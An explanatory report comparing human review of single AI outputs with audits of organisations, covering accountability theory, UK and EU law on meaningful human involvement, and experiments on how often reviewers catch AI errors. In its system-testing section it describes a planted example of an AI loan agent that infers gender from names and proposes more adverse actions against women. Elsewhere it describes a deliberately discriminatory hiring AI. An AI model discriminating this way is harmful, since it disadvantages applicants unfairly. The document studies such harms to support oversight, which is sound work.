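# Human Review of AI Outputs and Audits of the Organisations Behind Them: What Each Verifies and Who Answers

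## What is being checked, and what accountability means

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to screen loan applications, read medical scans, answer customers and, increasingly, act on their own. People check these systems in two main ways. In output review, a person looks at one output (a decision, a score, a text or an action) and accepts, changes or rejects it. In a process audit, an auditor examines the organisation behind the system, checking whether its policies, roles, records and controls for AI meet stated criteria and whether its staff follow them. Companies and lawmakers offer both as ways of holding AI to account, but the two verify different things. Whether either one amounts to accountability depends on who does it and what consequences can follow.

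### A lender with 400 wrong outputs a month

A hypothetical lender uses an AI system to screen 10,000 loan applications a month and mark each one for approval or refusal. The system gets 4% of them wrong, or 400 a month, meaning that a careful underwriter with the whole file and the lender's own rules would have decided the other way. Nobody at the lender has a list of these errors, which include both refusals of people who qualify and approvals of people who don't.

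A loan officer reviewing one of the refusals sees the applicant's income, debts and repayment history, the system's score, and perhaps the main factors behind the score. If the officer notices that the system counted a car loan twice, the officer can reverse the refusal, and the applicant gets the money. But the lender learns very little about the month's other decisions, because the officer cannot tell from one file whether the double-counting was an isolated error or caused a hundred other refusals. Fifty files drawn at random would contain about two wrong outputs on average, and the officer would still have to recognise them.

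An auditor at the same lender mostly sees documents. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the US Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other banking regulators, gives a fair idea of them: policies for using models, a statement of responsibilities, an inventory of the models in use, the results of validation (normally done before a model's first use), and later monitoring reports. Under this guidance, internal auditors judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff carry out the policies. They generally do not repeat the validation. The guidance is not binding and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would cover a statistical credit model but not a chatbot that interviews applicants.

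The auditor can establish from such records that the lender tests its model every quarter, that somebody with the authority to stop it reads the results, and that officers log their overrides. These findings don't establish whether a particular applicant got the right answer. Suppose the lender's own policy tolerates an error rate of up to 5%, and monitoring reports show a rate of 4%. The system is within policy, so the audit can still be clean in a month when 400 of 10,000 outputs were wrong. The auditor has made no mistake, because the criteria concerned the lender's conduct and the lender followed its policy.

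Anyone who wants to rely on these checks therefore needs to know what each one verifies, how well it does so when measured, who has to answer when a wrong output gets through, and how the two checks fit together.

### Reviews, tests and audits

The 4% figure has to come from a system test, in which somebody runs the system over many cases with known answers and counts the errors. This is a different activity from the officer's output review and the auditor's process audit. The Federal Reserve describes one version, called "outcomes analysis", in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened. For a lender, this works better for approvals than for refusals, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay.

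A system test can also expose patterns that no single case contains. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) construct an example in which an AI agent services loans. The agent proposes reminders, restructurings and account freezes, and a person reviews about 300 proposals a day. The agent has no data on gender but infers it from names. In a synthetic log of 6,000 accounts, it proposed adverse action against 36.9% of the holders it classed as women and 31.2% of those it classed as men. The two groups might have differed in risk, but among accounts of similar risk a gap of 6.0 percentage points remained on average. Darapaneni and colleagues planted the bias themselves, so the numbers are not evidence about real lenders, but the example shows that a test over the whole log can recover a bias that a reviewer reading one proposal at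 a time could not see.

The word "audit" is used both for tests of AI systems and for examinations of the organisations behind them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives as an example of an AI audit the news organisation ProPublica's examination of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for US courts, which reported racial bias in the program's scores. ProPublica studied the scores and not the vendor's management, so this was a system test. Many writers accept the broad usage, and in *Auditing of AI* (2024) the subject of an audit may be a person, an organisation or a technical system. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) points out that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is stricter, using "audit" for processes and "evaluation" for products. The difference matters because a board that hears "our AI passed its audit" may well believe that somebody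 measured the error rate. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023), which separates audits of AI systems from audits of an organisation's internal controls, warns that if the parties do not agree on the scope beforehand, the results will disappoint all of them.

Output review takes three forms, which differ in what the reviewer can still change. In one, the reviewer approves an output before it takes effect. The officer signs off each refusal before the letter goes out, so a wrong refusal that the officer spots never reaches the applicant. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call such a sign-off a gate because the process yields no decision without it. It is still a gate if the officer approves everything, but according to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), such a gate provides no oversight.

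The lender can also have officers review a sample of decisions, say 200 of last month's, after the letters have gone out. The lender can use their findings to adjust or retrain the system, so the review mainly benefits future applicants. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* do this kind of review when they read records of students' chats with an AI and give structured feedback on its answers. If the lender instead holds all its decisions for a Friday batch review before releasing them, Baum and Laux class the review with real-time oversight despite the delay, because the reviewers can still step in before anything takes effect.

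Review on appeal starts when a refused applicant objects, and is sometimes a legal right. An appeal can reverse the particular decision, which a later sample review usually does not, but only after the refusal has been in effect for a while. The cases reviewed are also unrepresentative, because many people who qualify accept a refusal without complaint, and hardly anyone appeals against a loan they should not have got.

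Process audits differ by who performs them. In ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a first-party audit is internal, such as when the lender's own audit department examines the lending team. A second-party audit is performed by an outsider with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer examining a supplier. If our lender bought its model, for example, it would be a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) and could audit the provider (the organisation that develops or supplies the system). *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes a similar case, in which a public body buys an AI product and needs it audited for bias. A third-party audit is performed by an independent body, either to certify the organisation (for instance, against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI) or because a law or regulator requires it.

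Definitions of "third party" differ on whether the audited organisation can hire the auditor. In ISO's scheme, a company that certifies the lender is a third party even when the lender hires and pays it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the same company "external" and reserves "third party" for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. The narrower definition seems to be a better guide to independence, but certification uses ISO's.

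Much writing on AI describes the human's role using the metaphor of a loop. In Darapaneni and colleagues' version, a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, treats "over" and "on" as the same in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, while *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) adds a human "in command", who holds ultimate authority. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that loose use of the metaphor obscures both what the person does and what results from it, and mostly serves to make systems look good. The criticism has merit, because "a human is in the loop" leaves open how long our loan officer spends on a file and what the officer can see in it.

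### The parts of accountability

The literature on accountability long predates the current worry about AI, and most of it concerns governments. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined the term narrowly to help establish whether European Union institutions really answered to anyone. Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a body it answers to, called a forum. The actor has to explain its conduct to the forum, which can question the explanation and judge the conduct. The actor may then face consequences, such as a fine, a lost post, bad publicity or a reward. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies this definition to AI, with a bank's loan decisions among the examples. Kun adds updating the system as a last step, on the ground that the purpose of judging past behaviour is to improve later behaviour.

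Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, even if nobody ever imposes them. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, think that an arrangement without enforcement can still count, as a surrogate. For checks on AI, the stricter view seems more useful because it shows what is missing. A lender that publishes its error rate to nobody in particular has been transparent but has not yet had to answer to anyone, and Bovens says explicitly that transparency alone is not enough.

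In the lender's case, the actor is the lender, one of its managers, or the company that supplied the model. The software is not the actor, because nobody can fine or embarrass it. In Kun's account, the forum likewise questions a party responsible for the AI.

All three checks contribute to the explanation, each for a different audience. Darapaneni and colleagues sort explanations into layers, three of which correspond well to the three checks. Output review can supply the applicant with an account of why they got their result; US law already requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. System tests provide aggregate results, broken down by group, for the public and policymakers. A process audit provides an account of how the organisation governed the system, for its board and its regulator. The lender's audit certificate, even if accurate, does not tell an applicant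 why she was turned down.

The loan officer judges an output, while the auditor judges conduct, which is what accountability is about in Bovens's definition. A reversed refusal is evidence that something went wrong, but it doesn't establish whether the lender was careless in buying, testing or monitoring the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes how a hospital might connect the review of individual outputs to the oversight of its own conduct. A radiologist overrides a single wrong reading, which by itself changes only that report. A safety officer then looks for patterns across such readings, and a governance committee restricts the AI to certain patient groups. An auditor can check whether this process exists and whether anyone uses it.

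The loan officer works for the lender and answers to it, as does whoever hears the appeal, unless an outside body takes it up. This can be real accountability within the firm, whether of an officer to a manager or of a development team to the board, but it is weak towards the applicant. Novelli and colleagues write, "To be accountable only to oneself means not being accountable at all." Internal audit has the same limit, and Verma and colleagues add that its results rarely reach anyone outside. A customer's audit or an independent one brings in an outside body, which is the main thing such audits contribute that a loan officer cannot.

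Even an independent auditor often has little power to impose penalties. Bovens observed this in government, where ombudsmen and many national audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually must leave enforcement to parliament. A private auditor can refuse a certificate, but only a regulator, a court or a large customer with the power to act on the finding can go further, such as by imposing a fine, cancelling a contract or ordering an organisation to stop using the model, and it has to read the finding first.

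## How a person reviews a single AI output

A loan officer can correct the double-counted car loan only if the lender's routing rule sends the file to an officer. The officer then needs enough information to spot the mistake, and has to recognise it and change the result. The officer also has to leave a record, or nobody else at the lender will hear of the problem.

### From the queue to the record

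A routing rule determines which outputs reach a human reviewer. The lender might send its officers every refusal, every application above a certain amount, a small random sample, or only cases with a confidence score below a threshold. Each rule leaves some outputs unreviewed. Officers who see only refusals will never see a wrong approval, and those who see only low-confidence cases will miss errors that came with a high score. The car loan could easily be one of those errors, since a duplicated debt need not lower the score.

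The officer can work only with what is on the screen. If the screen shows the score, the recommendation and the main factors behind it, one factor might be "high existing debt". That accurately describes how the system reached its answer, but it doesn't help the officer discover that the debt figure is wrong. To find the error, the officer needs the credit file, where the same loan appears under two reference numbers. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, success at spotting errors depends partly on whether they are detectable, as well as on the overseer's ability and the interventions available.

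The officer then decides whether to accept the output, and can accept a wrong one or reject a correct one. The better-known danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Researchers have measured how often reviewers miss errors, but reviewers without this bias can also make mistakes, such as misreading a payslip.

Reviewers may find it hard to act on their judgement. If a loan officer needs one click to confirm a refusal but a written justification and a manager's signature to reverse it, the lender has given its officers a reason to confirm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that poor design can leave people responsible for preventing harm but without the means to do so.

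Organisations can most easily neglect the step of recording the review, because the applicant gets the right answer without it. An override leaves some trace because the final result differs from the system's output, but agreement leaves much less. A log of 500 confirmations looks the same whether the officer read every file or none, unless it also shows what the officer opened, for how long, and why the officer agreed. The reason matters for overrides too. If the officer writes "duplicate debt" rather than "other", a colleague can search for other applicants with the same problem.

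### How much depends on the routing rule

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how strongly a routing rule can depend on technical choices that reviewers never see. Yorke had GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, assign one of 21 policy topics to each of 1,200 questions put to the UK's Prime Minister between 1997 and 2008. Accuracy was the share of its labels that matched the labels human coders had already given. Yorke compared eight configurations of the model, each of which a sensible organisation might choose. Some prompts included worked examples, some asked for reasoning before the label, and one mentioned the historical period.

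Accuracy varied only from 68.2% to 70.3%, and no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the configurations disagreed on how to label 24.3% of the questions. On 17.9%, some configurations matched the human coders and others did not. Similarly, a lender that rewrote its prompt could see no change in its error rate while a different set of applicants received the wrong answer.

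Part of this variation would have occurred even if the configuration had stayed the same. When Yorke ran the baseline configuration five times, pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 2.78% of labels. The other configurations differed from the baseline on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels. But the repeat runs took place about five months after the main experiment, and the model may have changed in that time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of configuration.

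Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that would send any output with a score below 0.99 to a person. The score was the highest probability that the model gave to any valid topic at a chosen point in its answer. The share of outputs flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across the eight configurations. At those rates, the same rule would send our lender's officers anything from 90 to 4,100 of the month's 10,000 applications, depending on the configuration.

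The number of files matters less than the number of errors in them. Yorke reports the accuracy of the unflagged outputs for two configurations, the baseline and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Readers can use these percentages to estimate how many wrong labels a reviewer would have had the chance to correct.

| Out of 1,200 questions | Baseline | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged for review | 432 | 11 |
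| Labels that differ from the human coding | 365 | 378 |
| Of these, flagged | 239 | 6 |
| Of these, never reaching a reviewer | 126 | 372 |

A reviewer who made no mistakes would still have left uncorrected about a third of the baseline's errors and nearly all of the errors made with step-by-step reasoning.

The scores behind the second column may not measure confidence in the final label at all, because when the model reasons before it answers, the procedure may read the score at a point before that label. The result is therefore not evidence that reasoning makes models overconfident. However, an organisation could build the same flaw into its own routing rule and notice only that its reviewers had few outputs to check. The study also covers one task and one older model, and no actual reviewers took part.

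Another rule is to run several configurations and send a person the cases on which they disagree. In Yorke's data, this would have flagged 291 questions but missed 191 on which all eight configurations gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. All eight use the same underlying model, so they can make the same mistakes. Leaving out the disputed questions also raised the baseline's measured accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels, so a supplier's accuracy figure may depend on which questions were left out.

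The human labels can also be disputed. In 2006 an MP asked about a women's refuge in financial crisis, and the coders filed the question under Law and Crime. Five configurations gave the same label and three gave Social Welfare, so a reviewer would have had to choose between two reasonable answers.

To see whether official rules deal with these problems, Yorke also analysed 37 policy documents current in October 2026, 19 from UK bodies and 18 from EU ones. Both the UK and EU bodies expect organisations to test their systems and have people oversee them. Some UK guidance describes sending uncertain or sensitive outputs to trained reviewers. A UK testing framework recommends testing the triggers for passing a case to a person, and whether non-technical users can spot errors.

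The documents mostly leave the choice of measures and pass marks to the organisations. The testing framework gives only an illustrative threshold, that reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. Guidance for public auditors in the UK recommends running the same prompt several times, and the EU's AI Act requires consistent performance from high-risk systems, but neither sets a common statistic for agreement between runs. The documents also do not consistently call for organisations to report how their routing rules behave. The UK documents emphasise public bodies checking their own use of AI but seldom specify what follows a failed check, while the EU documents put substantial testing duties on providers.

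Yorke studied what the documents require, which may differ from what organisations do. Yorke used AI tools to help code the passages and checked every entry. The gap still matters, because an organisation could appoint competent reviewers, as the guidance expects, but send them the wrong files. Yorke proposes a short record stating the review rule, who is responsible for the assessment and what triggers further action, though nobody has yet tested whether it helps.

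### What one file can and cannot show

A reviewer with a single file can check its facts against the original documents and find out things the system had no data on. For example, an applicant's income may have dropped for three months because she was on parental leave, and she may now be back at work on full pay. A model that works from bank deposits has data only on the drop, but an officer can phone her and ask about it.

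An officer who has worked through the file can also tell the applicant which debts counted against her and what evidence would change the result. If the officer only confirmed the score, the letter gives the system's reasons under the officer's name, and the officer may be unable to defend them when the applicant calls.

Some errors are hard to recognise as part of a pattern when a reviewer sees them one at a time. Yorke's sample contained 60 questions that human coders had filed under Public Lands, and the eight configurations produced 480 labels for them. Of these, 440 disagreed with the coders, mostly with the model choosing International Affairs or Government Operations instead. Someone reviewing one such question might correct the label and move on. Only a count over the whole set shows that Public Lands was almost absent from the model's labels.

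A gradual decline in accuracy is also hard to notice from individual files. If the lender's error rate rose from 4% to 6%, an officer who read 20 randomly chosen files a day would see, on average, 1.2 wrong outputs a day instead of 0.8. The daily number would vary by about one through chance, so even an officer who caught every error would have trouble noticing that errors had become 50% more common.

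A reviewer may also miss what an output leaves out. Yorke mentions Consult, a UK government tool under development that extracts themes from the public's responses to consultations and presents them on a dashboard. An official can check whether a theme on the dashboard appears in the responses, but can find a theme the tool missed only by reading the responses, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. A loan officer who reads an AI summary of a file instead of the file has the same problem.

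### What the law counts as review

European data protection law treats a decision differently depending on whether a person really took part in it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

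Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, which gives organisations a motive to add someone whose part is nominal. Wilson and colleagues worry that the public may learn very little about decisions that escape protection in this way. The Dutch regulator's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, under which an organisation cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". Baum and Laux note that the EU's Court of Justice has also held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A lender that buys in its scores therefore cannot assume that Article 22 does not apply just because an officer signs off at the end.

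LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from London's local-government technology office, distinguishes two legal functions of human review. Review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations must also provide it to comply with the rules on solely automated decisions. People subject to such decisions have rights to obtain human intervention, express their views and contest the result. At our lender, an officer who decides on a refusal before it goes out might take it outside those rules, while an officer who hears an appeal against an automated refusal helps the lender comply with them.

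The UK inherited Article 22, but new Articles 22A to 22D have applied in its place since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. While the bill was in Parliament, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that it would remove the existing right for every decision that does not use "special category" data, such as data on health or ethnicity. A British lender can now lawfully automate most of its refusals if it offers the safeguards.

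The part of the new Act headed *Data protection and privacy* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains what "meaningful" requires (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, take the relevant data into account, and have the authority and discretion to change the decision. The review has to happen before the decision applies to the person, and the organisation should keep a record of it.

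The ICO wants reviewers to meet these criteria for every decision. Spot-checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count either. The ICO gives the example of a bank that raises credit limits automatically and has a person look at a case only if the customer challenges it. It treats these decisions as lacking meaningful involvement. So of our lender's possible reviews, only the sign-off before the letter goes out could meet the criteria. Sampling last month's decisions would come too late to change how the law classifies them.

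A human sign-off can also fail, as the ICO found when it looked at recruitment. According to Keystone Law's *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI* (2026), the regulator spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and most believed their software only supported hiring managers' decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button for each one.

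Under this approach, one manager using one tool can make a human decision about one candidate and an automated decision about the next. That seems right, but it is awkward for lenders, because officers with a long queue will be tempted to study the borderline applications and reject the low-scoring ones quickly. The applicants whom the lender refuses would then get the least human attention.

These details could still change. On 13 November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, and Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that a statutory code is coming. Ministers can also specify by regulation which cases do or do not involve a person meaningfully under the parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018).

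Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a similar view to the ICO in September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes its view that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also found that people often do not know when AI affects them, which makes any right to a human review hard to use. The committee recommended a duty to disclose the use of AI in significant decisions and explain its purpose, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026). These recommendations to the government are not law.

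American lawmakers have not settled on a standard for human review. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* finds that bills variously call for "oversight", "meaningful review" and "affirmative review", and that they do not agree on whether a person makes the decision from the start or gets involved only on appeal.

### Taking part in a decision and being able to correct it

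An officer's role depends a lot on what happens if the officer does nothing. At a gate, such as the lender's sign-off, the refusals wait, because the officer is a necessary step in the decision. If the letters go out at five o'clock regardless, the officer can only intervene. Baum and Laux call this second arrangement a switch and consider it different in kind from a gate. An older scale of automation levels treats the switch as only slightly more automated, placing a computer that acts if a person approves next to one that gives a person limited time to veto.

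The two arrangements tend to fail differently. When an officer at a gate falls behind, applicants wait and the officer is under pressure to sign faster. An officer at a switch can fall behind without any visible delay, and the wrong letters go out. Baum and Laux think oversight may also be harder at a switch because the officer has to stay alert without the engagement that comes from handling each case.

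They argue that Article 22, as worded, requires a gate, and that someone who approves everything could satisfy it. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires effective oversight by a person who is prepared and able to intervene, and they think a good switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. Their criticism of the wording is fair, but it is weaker against the law as regulators now read it, since a token reviewer satisfies neither the EU guidelines nor the UK statute.

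The UK test is a poor guide to which review arrangement catches more mistakes. A skilled supervisor might be able to stop any of the lender's 10,000 decisions before it takes effect, but examine only the 300 most doubtful. On the ICO's approach, the other 9,700 would still be solely automated, even if this supervisor prevented more errors than tired officers signing every file. The classification still makes sense, because nobody considered those 9,700 people individually.

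The officer who signs each refusal is often also the person the lender expects to notice when the system is going wrong. Baum and Laux see a conflict here, because someone whose sign-off keeps the process moving is part of it and may be too close to criticise it. They suggest making a separate person responsible for monitoring patterns across cases, or designing the software to flag where the officer's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

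### The conditions for a real review

A review helps an applicant only if it would correct a wrong result. To do that, the officer needs information that reveals the error, the competence to recognise it, enough time to look, the independence to conclude that the system is wrong, and the authority to change the result. If any of these is missing, a wrong refusal will probably stand.

The ICO's criteria cover information, competence and authority. The Joint Committee adds independence. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need the permission and practical power to act within the time available. The ICO specifies when the review must happen but not how long the reviewer should have, although in its recruitment findings it criticises employers who could not show how managers coped with large volumes. Time is easy to check by dividing the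 length of a shift by the number of cases. The reviewer in Darapaneni and colleagues' example handles about 300 proposals a day, which leaves about 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift with no breaks.

Independence is harder to secure, because an employer cannot create it through a job description. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement without the system. A radiologist who examines the mammogram herself could. They contrast her with an intensive-care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has been reshaped by long use of an AI warning system, and who relies on that sense even when overriding the system. A loan officer who has spent three years looking at the score before the file may be in the same position, having learned to recognise bad applicants from the system the officer is supposed to check. The lender could have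 its officers decide some applications before seeing the score. This would take longer, but it would show how often their decisions differ from the system's.

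## How often reviewers catch AI errors

A loan officer with the right file, enough time and the authority to reverse an AI's refusal may still not notice that the refusal is wrong. Researchers measure how often this happens by showing people AI outputs that contain known errors. The results vary widely. In one experiment on mammograms, most radiologists followed wrong advice most of the time. In another, on photographs of birds, people working with an AI were more accurate than people or the AI alone.

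### Catch rates, false alarms and overrides

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer identifies as wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer marks as wrong. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who marks every output as wrong has a perfect catch rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people who work with AI, therefore requires measuring both together.

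Suppose the lender's officers catch 44% of wrong outputs and wrongly question 10% of correct ones. These rates are only illustrative, because they come from an experiment with teachers, described below. If the officers review all 10,000 applications, they catch 176 of the 400 errors and miss 224. They also question 960 of the 9,600 correct outputs. If they review a random tenth instead, they see about 40 errors and catch about 18, leaving about 382 uncaught.

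Reviewing every decision cuts the remaining error rate from 4% to 2.24%, but only if somebody then resolves every questioned file correctly. If the officers reversed every decision they doubted, they would correct 176 errors and create 960, leaving 1,184 wrong decisions that month instead of 400. With a catch rate of 44%, immediate reversal reduces errors only if the false alarm rate is below about 1.8%. At 10%, a doubt should lead to a second look at the file. The lender would have to pay for 1,136 second looks a month, and about 85% of them would concern decisions that were already right.

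An organisation can easily count how many outputs its reviewers override, but it can calculate the two rates only if it knows which outputs were wrong. The override share is a poor substitute for those rates. Suppose three officers each review the same 10,000 applications and reverse 1,136 of them.

| Officer | Errors corrected | Correct decisions reversed | Wrong decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
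| Reverses files at random | 45 | 1,091 | 1,446 |
| Catches 44%, with 10% false alarms | 176 | 960 | 1,184 |
| Catches every error | 400 | 736 | 736 |

All three have an override share of 11.4%. A very low share is also hard to interpret, because the officers may be inattentive or the outputs may be good.

Real overrides differ in quality just as much. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who see an algorithm's recommendation when deciding on bail. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than they would have by overriding at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A court that only counted overrides could not tell which judges improve on the algorithm.

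### Reviewers who missed errors

The 44% and 10% come from *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026). The researchers built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on their own, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away. They kept 26 of these planted errors for the analysis, all of which a viewer could verify from the video, and counted an error as caught if the participant disagreed with the score.

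The experts caught bigger errors more often. They caught 29% of the scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, the largest error possible on a five-point scale.

In some ways the experiment made errors easy to catch. The experts had instructions to verify the AI's scores and not copy them, and the planted errors made up about a fifth of the scores, compared with 4% of outputs at our lender. But teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the "missed" errors may have been differences of judgment. The experts agreed only moderately with each other before they saw the AI's scores, and a single researcher, who had read the AI's comments, decided the correct answers.

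Reviewers may also notice an error without correcting it. After seeing the AI's scores, the experts changed their own on 21% of the occasions when the AI's score was a planted error and on 17% of those when it was correct. The low rate of changes after planted errors is not necessarily a concern, because an expert who had already given a sensible score had no reason to change it when the AI gave a bad one. The experiment measured the experts' doubts about the AI's scores but didn't test what they would have done if they had been responsible for approving them.

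Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people notice when a reliable AI system starts making more errors. In the study, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI's recommendation for each. They had learned beforehand that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers controlled its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

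The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong every time in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of its errors there, compared with the 50% they would have caught by guessing. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

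Half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Their unaided accuracy held steady, but their confidence in it fell, and did so before their trust in the AI fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt their own hearing before they doubted the AI.

A real system's accuracy would rarely fall to zero within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, which may have confused people instead of alerting them. The participants also had no patient to examine. Still, they could replay the recording as often as they liked, and they mostly did not realise that their assistant had stopped working.

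Automation bias, which may explain such results, can produce two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, such as one to refuse a good applicant. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem, such as a forged payslip, because the system did not flag it.

The standard example of commission, where a reviewer follows a wrong AI suggestion, is an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes it. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.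 There was no real AI, nobody's health was at stake, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than in clinical use, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists but not how often they do so in a clinic.

Reviewers' failures to catch what an AI misses have received less attention. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without an AI that highlights suspicious areas. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. This is worrying for any lender whose officers assume that nothing is wrong when the AI gives no warning, although the sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included a high proportion of AI errors.

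The European Commission's research centre ran a much larger experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants in turn and chose one from each pair, with information on gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and each professional's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

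One group of professionals decided without an AI. A second group had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had an AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the third group that relying on its AI could lead them to discriminate, but participants followed the two AIs equally often. The professionals without an AI somewhat favoured women. Those with the AI that ignored gender favoured neither women nor men, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

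Yet even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. So reviewers can ignore much of what an AI recommends and still pass on its bias.

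The experiment can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because a bias across many choices does not make any single choice wrong. Participants also had a reason to follow the discriminatory AI, since most would have earned more by always following either AI. In interviews afterwards, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Loan officers may well do the same, so a lender can't count on them to resist a bias that looks profitable.

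### Reviewers who caught errors

Most of this evidence comes from artificial settings. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises empirical research on oversight for relying mostly on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks with indirect measures of success. One of the best studies of a real workplace had more encouraging results.

In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the child. The staff used the score, along with the call and the county's records, to decide whether to open an investigation. The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what the staff did with them.

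Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60% for investigation if the score should have been higher, and about 30% otherwise. Their suspicions were often right, as more than half of the investigated cases with too low a score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

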